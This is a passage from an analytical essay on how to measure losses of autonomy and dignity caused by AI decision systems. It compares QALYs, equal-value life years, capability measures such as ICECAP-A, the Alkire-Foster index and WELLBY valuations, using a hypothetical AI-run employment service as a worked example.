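The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, made a similar charge in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019) and recommended that policymakers stop using QALYs. ICER, a private American institute that assesses whether drug prices are fair, responded that cost-effectiveness analysis should never discriminate, but that patients deserve to know whether a treatment improves their quality of life. This is a good argument for measuring quality of life, but it doesn't justify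 valuing one person's survival at 14 QALYs and another's at 20.

Published analyses favour the QALY's defenders. In *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues examined 11 analyses of treatments for chronic diseases such as arthritis and diabetes. In nine of them, treatment produced more QALYs or better value for money for the disabled group. One possible reason is that people in poor health have more room to improve, since someone with a weight of 0.5 can gain 0.4, while someone at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1. But a treatment that adds years without relieving a disability still produces Harris's result.

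The dispute also concerns who should set the weights. ISPOR's *Disability and Health State Utility Values* objects that most weights come from the general public, and that there is no evidence that people without disabilities can accurately report the experiences of those who have them. In social care, however, Netten, Burge and colleagues (2012) found in *Outcomes of social care for adults* that people who used services and members of the public had broadly the same priorities.

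### Equal-value years, severity and the law

*Equal-value life years* avoid Harris's objection by giving every added year the same weight, whoever lives it. If that weight is 0.85, saving either person in Harris's example gains 20 × 0.85 = 17. But PIPC, an American patient advocacy group, points out that this method ignores improvements in quality of life during the added years. A drug that saved the disabled person and also raised their weight from 0.7 to 0.8 would still score 17, the same as a drug that only saved them.

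ICER reports both QALYs and equal-value life years. According to ICER's *2026 Launch Price and Access Report* (2026), the price of Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug, would have to fall by 18.8 percent to meet a threshold of $150,000 per equal-value life year, and by 66.4 percent to meet one of $100,000 per QALY. Part of that difference comes from the different dollar thresholds. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund argued in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that reporting equal-value years alongside QALYs doesn't make the QALYs lawful.

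NICE relies on QALYs every day but doesn't weight them all equally. Its *severity modifier* gives more weight to QALYs gained by patients with more severe conditions. NICE compares the QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those of healthy people of the same age and sex. If patients lose at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95 percent of what healthy people can expect, NICE multiplies a treatment's QALY gains by 1.7. For smaller but still serious losses, the multiplier is 1.2.

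American law restricts particular uses of the QALY. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids the health secretary to use a dollars-per-QALY threshold to determine coverage or payment in Medicare, the programme for older and disabled people. AAFA (2023), an asthma and allergy charity, quoted the passage in a letter to regulators. *Value assessment methods* (2024), a federal regulation, bars organisations that receive federal health funds from denying disabled people equal access to services by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. That rule targets Harris's case and still allows improvements in quality of life to be measured.

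The House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 for a broader ban in February 2024. The Biden administration objected that it would weaken public health efforts, according to Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* (2024). A new version, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, would cover all federal health programmes, but by June 2026 it had only been referred to committees. QALYs could also enter Medicare indirectly. *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026), by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, points out that a proposal to tie American drug prices to those abroad would import prices that other countries set with QALYs.

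England has moved in the opposite direction. NICE (2026) announced in April that it would consider treatments good value at up to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. On 27 August it adopted new EQ-5D weights, based on more recent surveys of the British public. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the drug industry's trade association, explains that life-extending treatments will generally look better under the new weights and treatments that only improve quality of life will look worse. In the latter group, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59 percent with no change in the drugs or their effects on patients, although NICE warned that this estimate came from only ten appraisals.

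### Four premises for an autonomy weight

An "autonomy weight" would state how much of a healthy year people lose by living for a year with less autonomy. It requires four premises:

1. Researchers can describe the state.
2. People can trade it against length of life.
3. Their trades are stable.
4. Researchers can add the results across people.

Two questionnaires come close to providing such a weight, and both use death as the zero point, unlike the capability questionnaire ICECAP-A in the next section. Netten and colleagues created a "social care QALY" that covers several aspects of life, including control over daily life, dignity and occupation. They based its weights on the choices of 1,000 members of the public, and used time trade-offs with 117 people to fix the position of death on the scale. The EQ Health and Wellbeing questionnaire (EQ-HWB) extends the QALY beyond health. *Valuing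 the EQ Health and Wellbeing Short Using Time Trade-Off* (Mukuria, Peasgood and colleagues, 2023) reports trial weights for its nine-question version, based on interviews with 520 people.

| Measure | Worst level | Loss compared with the best level |
|---|---|---|
| **Social care QALY** | No control over daily life | 0.203 |
| | Doing nothing one values or enjoys | 0.161 |
| | Treatment that completely undermines how one sees oneself | 0.119 |
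| **EQ-HWB, nine questions** | Feeling no control most or all of the time | 0.082 |
| | Very severe physical pain | 0.372 |

The social care figures follow from Netten and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the sum of the eight domain weights by 0.203 and subtracts 0.466. For dignity, the domain weight falls from 0.847 to 0.263, which lowers the result by (0.847 − 0.263) × 0.203 = 0.119.

In a time trade-off, respondents judge what a life would be like to live. Most people can imagine having no control over their day. It is harder to imagine being a contented user whose beliefs an AI has distorted, because that life feels normal to the person living it. Researchers could describe the distortion to respondents, for instance by telling them that they would be content but wrong about their job prospects, but neither questionnaire does so.

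Dignity has levels to describe only when it means treatment rather than status. In the social care measure, people report how the way they are helped and treated affects how they think and feel about themselves, so, like other dignity surveys, it records only feelings. *EQ Health and Wellbeing EQ-HWB* lists stigma and feeling good about oneself among the topics of the full EQ-HWB's 25 questions, but the nine-question version omits both.

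People are mostly willing to give up some length of life for goods such as dignity. Only two of Mukuria and colleagues' respondents refused to give up any time. But the way researchers score refusals is troubling. Netten and colleagues accepted that some people refuse on ethical or religious grounds, and kept respondents who rated every state at 1.0. Someone who believes that nobody should trade life for dignity is then counted as thinking that losing dignity does no harm. An assessor should report refusals separately instead of averaging them in.

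Multiplying by time also suits pain better than humiliation. Netten and colleagues' worst state, with all eight domains at their lowest level, has a weight of −0.171. A person who spends five minutes in that state instead of the best one loses 1.171 × 5 minutes, or about six minutes of healthy life. That is far too little for a strip search that the victim remembers for decades. The assessor could add the years of distress afterwards, but would still record almost no loss for a victim who recovers quickly. Measuring harms to autonomy raises a similar problem, since an adviser can mislead a jobseeker in one minute about a choice that shapes the next thirty years.

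**Stability.** The two surveys gave different results for control. Netten and colleagues' respondents considered having none the worst outcome in any of the eight domains, while in the EQ-HWB survey control had one of the lowest weights. Mukuria and colleagues call for research into the discrepancy. Control may look less important next to severe pain than next to an untidy home, in which case its weight depends partly on what else is on the list. The dignity weights are also odd. Treatment that "sometimes" undermines people's view of themselves scores 0.112 below the best level, and treatment that "completely" does so scores only 0.006 lower still.

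Researchers are still revising the EQ-HWB. In 2025, *Qualitative testing of potential modifications to the EQ-HWB EMV2.1* described changes to the control question and others, and the questionnaire is still labelled "experimental". The new EQ-5D weights show that even well-established health weights can shift enough to change which treatments look worthwhile. An assessor should therefore test whether a conclusion about autonomy holds under both available sets of weights.

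Researchers can always add up losses across people, but the total is meaningful only if a loss of 0.1 is equally bad for everyone and many small losses can be as bad as a few large ones.

### One million jobseekers and 25 deaths

Suppose each of the one million jobseekers loses 0.001 QALYs through lost autonomy under design A, in which the AI decides alone. The total loss is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 QALYs. An accident that kills 25 people, each of whom would have lived another 40 healthy years, also causes a loss of 25 × 40 = 1,000 QALYs.

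A critic could reject the 0.001 as too small to measure reliably. It amounts to less than nine hours of healthy life per person, and a time trade-off over ten years would have to detect that people would give up less than four days. The smallest loss of control in the EQ-HWB, from "never" to "only occasionally" feeling that one has no control, has a weight of 0.004 with a standard error of 0.006. If every jobseeker suffered that loss for a year, the 95 percent interval for the total would run from a gain of about 8,000 QALYs to a loss of about 16,000, which is too wide to distinguish a loss of 1,000 from no loss at all.

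But a critic can accept the figure, and the premise that losses of autonomy and losses of life belong on one scale, and still deny that equal totals make the outcomes equally bad. Each jobseeker might gladly give up nine hours of life to keep control over their job search, but in that trade the same person bears the loss and gets the benefit. It doesn't follow that 25 people should die to spare a million others the loss of nine hours each. A later section covers the general dispute about adding small losses.

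Severity modifiers only partly answer this critic's objection. If the assessor applied NICE's multiplier of 1.7 to the deaths and left the small losses unweighted, the accident would count as 1,700 QALYs, more than the jobseekers' loss. But the totals would be equal again if there were 1.7 million jobseekers.

Converting the total to money can reverse the verdict on design A. At ICER's threshold of $100,000 per QALY, 1,000 QALYs are worth $100 million, less than the $250 million that the service saves in pay. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, the 25 deaths with the same QALY total are worth $355 million, more than the saving. An assessor who converts QALYs to deaths and then to dollars therefore changes the answer with no new information about jobseekers, because health payers and transport regulators use different prices.

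The total also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. A loss of 1,000 QALYs could be a tiny loss to everyone, or a loss of 0.082 each to about 12,200 people who feel no control most or all of the time for a year. The service could help those 12,200 by giving them a caseworker, while a tiny loss to everyone would call for a change in the whole system. An assessment should therefore state how many people suffer losses of each size before it gives a total.

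The weights are more useful in a break-even analysis based on losses large enough to measure. At $100,000 per QALY, design A's saving is worth 2,500 QALYs. Going from "never" to "sometimes" feeling that one has no control lowers the EQ-HWB value by 0.045, so about 56,000 jobseekers, or one in 18, would have to experience that change for a year to cancel out the saving. On the social care measure, going from as much control as one wants to "some control" but not enough lowers the value by 0.093, so about 27,000 would be enough. The service could survey jobseekers in a trial to see whether the real number is near that range.

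## Capability measures: counting what people are free to do

A survey of whether jobseekers feel they have lost some control would miss a shop assistant who happily accepts a care course without knowing that the service used to offer bookkeeping too. The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen set out in the 1980s, judges how well off people are by what they are free to do and be. On this view, no longer having the option of bookkeeping is a loss even if the shop assistant doesn't notice it.

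### Fasting and starving

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is what a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in a strike. A capability is the real freedom to do or be it. In a standard example used in the paper, someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. They have the same functioning but very different capabilities.

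To be truly free to do something, people need more than permission or resources. They also need what Sen's followers call *conversion factors*, which let them turn a resource into something they can do. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI notices constraints that people leave unstated, lists personal factors such as health and literacy, social factors such as law and custom, and environmental factors such as distance and the state of the economy. A bicycle gives its owner far more freedom in the Netherlands than in a desert, and a free training place 60 kilometres away is little use to a jobseeker without a car.

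London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put this into a formula based on Sen's notation:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here *x* is the person's resources, *s* is the conditions of their society, *c* is their own characteristics, and *f* is the way they choose to use the resources. The set of functionings they achieve is *b*. Their freedom, *Q*, is the set of every *b* they could achieve by choosing different resources or using them differently.

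When the service drops the bookkeeping course, the shop assistant's *Q* shrinks. If they would have chosen the care course anyway, *b* stays the same, as do their earnings, health and satisfaction, so an assessor who measures only those outcomes will find no loss.

A larger *Q* isn't always better, though, so somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. Ratti and Graves point out that the capability to become a hitman adds nothing to a flourishing life.

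### Nussbaum's list and its thresholds

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that governments should secure each of them for everyone up to a threshold, because a life below it is not worthy of human dignity. In the terms used earlier, people below the threshold keep their dignity as status, which is why they are owed something better. Ratti and Graves note that it isn't clear where the threshold lies.

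Autonomy and dignity both have a clear place on the list. Practical reason, the ability to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life, is close to autonomy. Affiliation includes being treated as an equal and not being humiliated, which is dignity in the sense of how people are treated. Meaningful work fits less well. Control over one's environment covers the chance to seek a job and to have the respect of one's colleagues, but a person can have both and still do work that serves no purpose.

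Sen preferred to draw up a list of capabilities for each context, as *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains, while Nussbaum wanted one list for all. Sen's method lets the people affected choose what matters to them. But if the employment service wrote its own list, it could leave out what design A takes away, such as a human hearing. A reasonable compromise is to fix the broad headings in advance and let jobseekers help decide what counts as evidence under each.

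### ICECAP-A and its zero point

The ICECAP-A questionnaire measures capability with five questions, one each on stability, attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Its developers drew these attributes from interviews with 36 people about what was important in their lives, then held 18 more interviews to settle the wording, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*. Each attribute has four levels, from 1 for no capability to 4 for full capability, which gives 1,024 possible combinations of answers. The top level of autonomy is "I am able to be completely independent".

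Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*, used *best–worst scaling* to value the levels. Interviewers presented 413 adults in Britain with 16 imaginary situations each. Every situation combined all five attributes at various levels, such as complete independence with very little love or friendship, and respondents chose the best and worst thing about it. Each level appeared four times across the 16 situations.

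Levels that people chose more often as best, and less often as worst, received higher values. Flynn and colleagues estimated these values with a statistical model and rescaled them so that the lowest levels of the five attributes add up to 0 and the highest levels add up to 1.

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stability** | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
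| **Attachment** | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| **Autonomy** | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| **Achievement** | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| **Enjoyment** | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

A person's score is the sum of five values, one from each row. Someone who falls from level 4 to level 3 on autonomy loses 0.032, while someone who falls from level 2 to level 1 loses 0.077. If design A caused the smaller fall for a million jobseekers for a year, the total loss would be about 32,000 years of full capability. The larger fall would produce the same total loss if it affected about 415,000 people for a year.

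Best–worst scaling avoids one difficulty with QALY weights, because nobody has to say how many years of life they would give up. But zero on ICECAP-A means having no capability, whereas zero on the QALY scale means being dead. Dead people also have no capability, but Flynn and colleagues did not want to treat being alive without capability as equivalent to being dead. An earlier version of the questionnaire, for older people, had the same zero point, partly because it was meant to find people in great need rather than to weigh length of life against its quality.

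An assessor therefore can't convert ICECAP-A losses into QALYs. Flynn and colleagues suggest that a study could include deaths by counting them as a loss of all capability. This is awkward, because a year lived at the lowest level on every attribute would count the same as a year lost to death.

The values are also averages over people who disagreed. Flynn and colleagues' model divides the respondents into 216 who cared most about attachment and 197 who cared most about stability, with autonomy a close second. Their published coefficients imply that autonomy accounts for about 14 percent of the whole scale in the first group and 22 percent in the second. Lonelier people tended to put more weight on stability and autonomy. Researchers also use the values in other countries. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, a Chinese study, used the British values because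 China had none. An assessor should at least check whether a conclusion holds under both groups' values, and preferably ask a sample of jobseekers for theirs.

A narrower problem is that the autonomy question combines two things a person can have separately. *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression* traces the question to interviewees' wish to be their own person and not a liability to others. A disabled woman who makes all her own decisions but needs a carer to carry them out might choose a low level. A jobseeker who runs a household alone might choose the highest, even though an AI decides what work they may look for.

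ICECAP-A can be used on a large scale. *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing* applied it to the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK, Australia and the Netherlands. Participants described their lives before the first restrictions, during them and at the time of the survey, so the first two answers relied on memory. The employment service can avoid relying on memory by surveying jobseekers before it introduces the AI.

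### Observing a freedom that nobody uses

ICECAP-A records what people believe they can do, which may differ from what they can actually do. The shop assistant might honestly report full autonomy without having it. Reading their conversations with the AI might not help either, because *HEARSAYBENCH* points out that people rarely write about the constraints they live with every day.

Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, discuss how hard it is to measure freedoms that people don't exercise. Someone who never criticises the government still has freedom of speech if they could criticise it safely. In other cases, they accept a change in behaviour as evidence. If a kind of algorithm makes young people lonelier and they see less of each other, their capability for a social life has plausibly shrunk, even though nothing forbids them to meet.

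This inference can be wrong. If fewer jobseekers ask to change their course after the AI arrives, asking may have become pointless, or the first suggestion may have improved. The service could find out by submitting 500 well-founded requests from test accounts. If 300 succeed under design C and only 50 under design A, jobseekers have lost much of their freedom to change course, including those who never tried to use it. The service would still need a survey to learn whether real jobseekers know they can ask, and whether fear of losing their benefits stops them.

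### Counting people with several losses

Tests and surveys of this kind produce separate results for each freedom. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, devised a way to combine them that gives priority to people who lack several things at once. The United Nations uses the method to compare poverty between countries. Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, break it down into steps, which come to this:

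1. Choose the dimensions, and for each one a cutoff below which a person counts as deprived.
2. Give each dimension a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Add up the weights of each person's deprivations to get their score.
4. Choose a second cutoff, the score at which a person counts as poor.
5. Multiply the share of people who are poor (*incidence*) by their average score (*intensity*).

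Suppose the employment service checks 1,000 jobseekers on four dimensions, each with a weight of 0.25. A jobseeker counts as deprived in:

- **Choice**, if they can't refuse or change a course without losing benefits.
- **Range**, if all the courses and vacancies on offer are in one occupation.
- **Hearing**, if nothing they say can change the decision.
- **Worthwhile work**, if no offer uses a skill they have or want to learn.

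The second cutoff is two deprivations. If 300 jobseekers have two and 100 have three, 400 of the 1,000 reach the cutoff, so incidence is 0.4. Intensity is (300 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.75) / 400 = 0.5625. The index is 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.225. This equals the 900 deprivations these 400 people have, divided by the 4,000 there would be if all 1,000 jobseekers had all four. Alkire and Foster interpret the index as a measure of "unfreedom".

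The result depends on the second cutoff. Suppose another 350 jobseekers have one deprivation and the remaining 250 have none.

| Deprivations needed | Incidence | Intensity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 0.75 | 0.417 | 0.3125 |
| **Two** | 0.4 | 0.5625 | 0.225 |
| **Three** | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| **Four** | 0 | None to average | 0 |

Alkire and Foster see problems with both the lowest and the highest possible cutoff. With many dimensions, a cutoff of one deprivation classifies most of the population as poor. Requiring a deprivation in every dimension leaves out someone who lacks everything except good health. Earlier researchers had chosen cutoffs in between, such as three out of 26 deprivations in a 1985 study of poverty in Britain.

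Moving the cutoff can also reverse a comparison between designs. If 500 jobseekers had two deprivations under a second design and nobody had more, its index would be 0.25 at a cutoff of two, worse than the 0.225 above. At a cutoff of three, its index would be 0, better than the first design's 0.075.

A high cutoff hides small losses to many people. If the 250 jobseekers with no deprivations all lost their hearing and nothing else, the index at a cutoff of two would stay at 0.225, because the method leaves out the losses of anyone below the cutoff. At a cutoff of one, it would rise from 0.3125 to 0.375. An assessor worried about societal-scale harm should also report the index at the lowest cutoff.

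The method suits autonomy and dignity because it works with ordinal scales. It uses only whether a person falls below the cutoff, so nobody has to know the distance between "rarely heard" and "never heard". But it can't record a deeper loss once a person is below the cutoff.

The index also needs weights, and setting them equal is itself a judgement. Suppose the assessor gives choice a weight of 0.4 and the other dimensions 0.2 each, and sets the second cutoff at a score of 0.5. If all 100 jobseekers with three deprivations lack choice, but only 150 of the 300 with two do, the other 150 score 0.4 and no longer count. The index falls to (150 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.17, although nobody's circumstances have changed. The Life Course Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that Gallegos, Yalonetzky and Azpitarte found such comparisons can be highly sensitive to weights and cutoffs.

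The service should therefore calculate the index for several sets of weights and every cutoff. If design A is worst in all of them, jobseekers and officials can agree that it is the worst design without agreeing on the weights.

The service can also split the index by group. If 200 of the 1,000 jobseekers are disabled and their index is 0.425, the index for the other 800 is (0.225 − 0.2 × 0.425) / 0.8 = 0.175. A gap like this is a reason to look for a conversion factor the service has overlooked, such as a course in a building without a lift. The index requires data on every dimension for the same people, so the service can't combine one survey about choice with another about hearings.

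### The Human Impact Scorecard

Proposals for applying capabilities to AI have mostly used the list of capabilities without the calculations. Jenkins and Nericcio propose a *Human Impact Scorecard*, which an organisation could use to choose between AI systems. The assessor identifies the field the system will operate in and that field's goals, selects the capabilities closest to those goals, and finds an established measure for each. The capabilities come from a list of 12, mainly Nussbaum's with a healthy natural environment added.

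In one of their case studies, which they call "lightly fictionalized", an official at the US Department of Homeland Security has to choose a facial recognition system for a secure building. Product A is more accurate but needs more detailed images and other biometric data.

| Capability | Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full life** | QALYs saved | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| **Bodily integrity** | Reported sense of security | +2.3 | +1.4 |
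| **Affiliation** | Discomfort about privacy | 7 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |

Jenkins and Nericcio conclude that product A sacrifices much more privacy for a marginal gain in QALYs. The scorecard shows this trade-off, but calling the gain "marginal" depends on a judgment about how much 0.4 QALYs matter. Jenkins and Nericcio leave the weighing to multi-criteria decision analysis, which a later section covers. In another of their cases, a director at a technology firm is deciding how to improve software that predicts reoffending. One option is better on every line, so the director doesn't need weights.

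The measures are a bigger weakness. Two of the three lines record how people feel rather than what they are free to do. If staff stopped minding the scans, product A's score would improve even though they had regained no privacy. Jenkins and Nericcio warn against choosing whatever is easiest to measure, and cite evidence that very poor people often name powerlessness, shame and humiliation as their chief concerns. Yet they also want a non-expert to be able to complete the assessment within a few hours, which is enough time to copy existing figures but not to find out whether jobseekers can refuse a course.

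### From audits to dignity thresholds

Ratti and Graves use capabilities to guide ethics audits, with medical AI as their example. They advise auditors to ask which central capability a tool affects and then examine the conversion factors, since a tool can work as intended and still give patients no new freedom. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) distinguishes asking whether a system's tasks and goals fit a society's values from changing the system's data or model to reflect those values. The difference matters for design A, where better training data could remove a bias from the course recommendations but jobseekers still couldn't refuse them.

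Neither paper provides a scale or a point at which a loss becomes unacceptable. *CA-CI* (Roemmich, Martin and Schaub, 2026) proposes such a point by combining Nussbaum's thresholds with contextual integrity, a theory that judges the use of personal information by the norms of the setting it comes from. In this framework, a harm is significant if it pushes any of the ten capabilities below the minimum for a dignified life. A practice violates dignity if it makes that minimum impossible to reach. If it only makes the minimum harder to reach, and the organisation can fix the problem, the risk is high and the organisation must reduce it.

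Roemmich and colleagues' main example is software that detects tired workers, which the EU's AI Act can allow for safety reasons. An ordinary privacy review would check who can see the alerts. The researchers also ask whether supervisors might take tiredness for a lack of commitment, and whether the personnel department might use the alerts in performance reviews. Either could damage a worker's standing among colleagues even if nobody leaked any data. One remedy is to keep the alerts out of performance records.

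A fixed minimum is particularly useful for detecting slow losses. Suppose jobseekers get slightly worse each year at planning a search without the AI. An assessor who compares each year only with the one before may never find a change worth reporting. Comparing every year with the same minimum would show when people fall below it.

But Roemmich and colleagues don't quantify any threshold, and they leave testing and calibration to future research. A threshold also doesn't measure losses above it. A well-qualified engineer could lose half of their options and still have enough for a dignified life. A court that only has to decide whether a practice is intolerable may accept this, but a minister comparing designs B and C would want to know about the engineer's loss too.

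### A trial with tools in public use

The scorecard, the audits and the dignity thresholds come only with invented or hypothetical examples. In *CARE*, however, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that the public already used: Google Search, ChatGPT-4o mini and Layla's Got You, a simpler chatbot about sexual health. Twelve participants each used all three to research one question, such as whether birth control causes depression. They had up to ten minutes per tool, assessed each one for the relevant capabilities and then gave an interview. The researchers coded the transcripts and linked their findings to Nussbaum's list.

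The same feature helped some people and hindered others. Google's separate links let participants compare sources, but some found the reading too much effort. ChatGPT gave clear answers that people could act on, but its confident tone led one participant to trust it despite knowing better. Another, who was more sceptical of AI, wanted to check the sources. Zhong and colleagues treat professional background, gender identity and experience with AI as conversion factors that explain these differences.

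The study had twelve mostly well-educated participants in the United States, so it can't show how common these effects are. It also stopped at the end of the session, so it didn't establish whether anyone could then get the care they wanted. The researchers counted many things as constraints on a capability, including frustration with a chatbot that kept repeating itself. Without a threshold, this approach puts ten minutes of annoyance in the same category as a lasting loss of freedom.

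An average would still hide these opposite effects, as it could have in the hospital pharmacy with the robot. Suppose an AI adviser raises 1,000 jobseekers from level 2 to level 3 on ICECAP-A's autonomy question because they can now understand their options, and lowers another 1,000 from level 3 to level 2 because they stop checking its advice. The average change is zero, so the service should publish both numbers and find out whose scores fell.

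## Wellbeing indices and the problem of adaptation

An assessor who measures capabilities has to decide which ones matter. An assessor who uses a wellbeing survey doesn't, because respondents weigh autonomy, dignity, work and other things for themselves when they say how their lives are going. Governments already collect these answers, and the UK government assigns them a monetary value. But people may stop missing what they have lost, and the survey results will then not show the loss.

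### Satisfaction, feeling and flourishing

Researchers ask about wellbeing in three main ways:

- **Life satisfaction:** "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?"
- **Momentary feeling:** "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?"
- **Flourishing:** "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life."

The UK's Office for National Statistics asks the questions on satisfaction and happiness, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The statement about purpose comes from the Flourishing Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 2010. Respondents rate eight statements from 1 to 7. One of these, on whether people respect them, bears on dignity, but none is about autonomy.

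People can give different answers when asked how they feel, whether what they do is worthwhile, and how they judge their life overall. Someone nursing a dying parent may have felt wretched yesterday and still find the work deeply worthwhile. An assessor who wants to know how a jobseeker felt during an interview should ask about feelings on the same day, because one bad hour will hardly affect the jobseeker's overall judgment of their life.

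### The price of a WELLBY

A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which tells British officials how to include wellbeing when comparing policies, values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

The lower figure comes from the value of a QALY, £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the guidance assumes that a life as bad as death would rate 1. A QALY is therefore equivalent to seven points, which makes each point worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023.

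The higher figure comes from data on income. Life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so an extra pound matters less to a richer person. At average earnings of £30,673, each extra pound adds about 1.96 / 30,673 points of life satisfaction, so one point is worth £30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649. HM Treasury rounded both figures and took the midpoint.

OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* calls the evidence behind the value "widespread and robust". That is generous, because the lower figure depends on an assumption about which score is as bad as death. A small British study cited in the guidance put that score at around 2 instead of 1, which would raise the lower figure to £11,693 (£70,158 / 6).

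The 2021 value still stands. In February, the government issued a new edition of its main appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026). Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that in June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance. Reeves pointed to the 2021 text and announced no new value. Officials must adjust the £13,000 for inflation and growth. If prices had risen by 25 percent since 2019 and real income per head by 1 percent, the adjusted value would be 13,000 × 1.25 × 1.01^1.3, or about £16,500.

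The price is the same for everyone, so a poor jobseeker's loss counts as much as a rich one's.

### A loss of £650 million that is hard to see

Suppose design A lowers the life satisfaction of one million jobseekers by 0.05 points for a year. The loss is 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000 WELLBYs, which at £13,000 each is £650 million, with a range of £500 million to £800 million. Even the bottom of the range is well above the $250 million that design A saves in pay.

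To find out whether satisfaction has really fallen, the service could assign jobseekers at random to design A or design C and compare the averages. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80 percent power. With a standard deviation of 2, the service would need 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 0.0025 = 25,088 people in each group.

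Most trials are far smaller. If the service surveyed 5,000 people per group and found no difference, the 95 percent interval would still run from a fall of 0.08 points to a rise of 0.08. Across a million people, a fall of 0.08 is valued at about £1 billion. An assessor should report the interval in money, because readers may be reassured by a finding of "no significant effect" that doesn't rule out a loss of that size.

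The loss that would just cancel out design A's savings is even harder to detect. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, $250 million is about £192 million, or 14,800 WELLBYs. That is 0.015 points per jobseeker, and detecting it would take about 280,000 people per group, or more than half of all jobseekers across both groups.

The service would need fewer respondents if it surveyed the same people before and after the change. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.6, about 16,000 people per group are enough to detect a fall of 0.05. Assigning whole offices instead of individuals would require more people, because jobseekers in the same town share a labour market. With 200 respondents per office and just 1 percent of the variation lying between offices, the number needed without the earlier survey triples to about 75,000 per group.

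### Sour grapes

Even a perfectly precise survey could miss a loss that people have adapted to. In the fable that gave Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. The fox no longer wants the grapes because it can't have them, but doesn't realise this is why.

Amartya Sen argued that long deprivation can teach people to want only what seems possible. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group.

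As an objection to wellbeing indices, the argument has four premises:

1. People judge their lives partly by what they hope for.
2. People who lose options tend to lower their hopes to fit what remains.
3. Once their hopes have fallen far enough, they report being as satisfied as before.
4. They are still worse off, because they are less free.

If all four hold, a satisfaction score can miss a real loss, and it will be least reliable for the people who have been deprived the longest.

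There is good evidence that people judge their lives by comparison. HM Treasury notes that one person's pay rise can make others less satisfied. People vary more in whether they lower their hopes. A welder whom the service sends on a care course might become resigned to it or get angrier every month.

A return to the old score is ambiguous. Someone who reports a 7 before and after losing the use of their legs may have lowered their standards, or may have found new friends and skills and have a life that is just as good. Assuming self-deception would repeat the mistake that disabled people object to in QALY weights. Elster suggested a way to tell the difference. People who stopped wanting something only because they couldn't have it should want it again once they can, while a preference based on experience should last. After a year, the service could offer the welder and others like them a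 free choice of courses with no penalty. If many of them went straight back to their old trade, their contentment with care work would look like an adaptation to having no choice.

The claim that less freedom makes people worse off is a moral one, so no survey can test it. Anyone who thinks that only a person's experience of life matters will reject it, and will see no loss when the shop assistant happily takes the care course. People who prefer capability measures do so largely because they accept the claim.

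### Unemployment, freedom and attention

Defenders of satisfaction data reply that people don't adapt to everything. HM Treasury cites a British estimate that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.38 to 0.53), on top of the effect of lost income. Life satisfaction stays low for as long as the person is out of work. In European data, high job autonomy is associated with life satisfaction 0.23 points higher, though it is unclear how much of this difference the autonomy causes.

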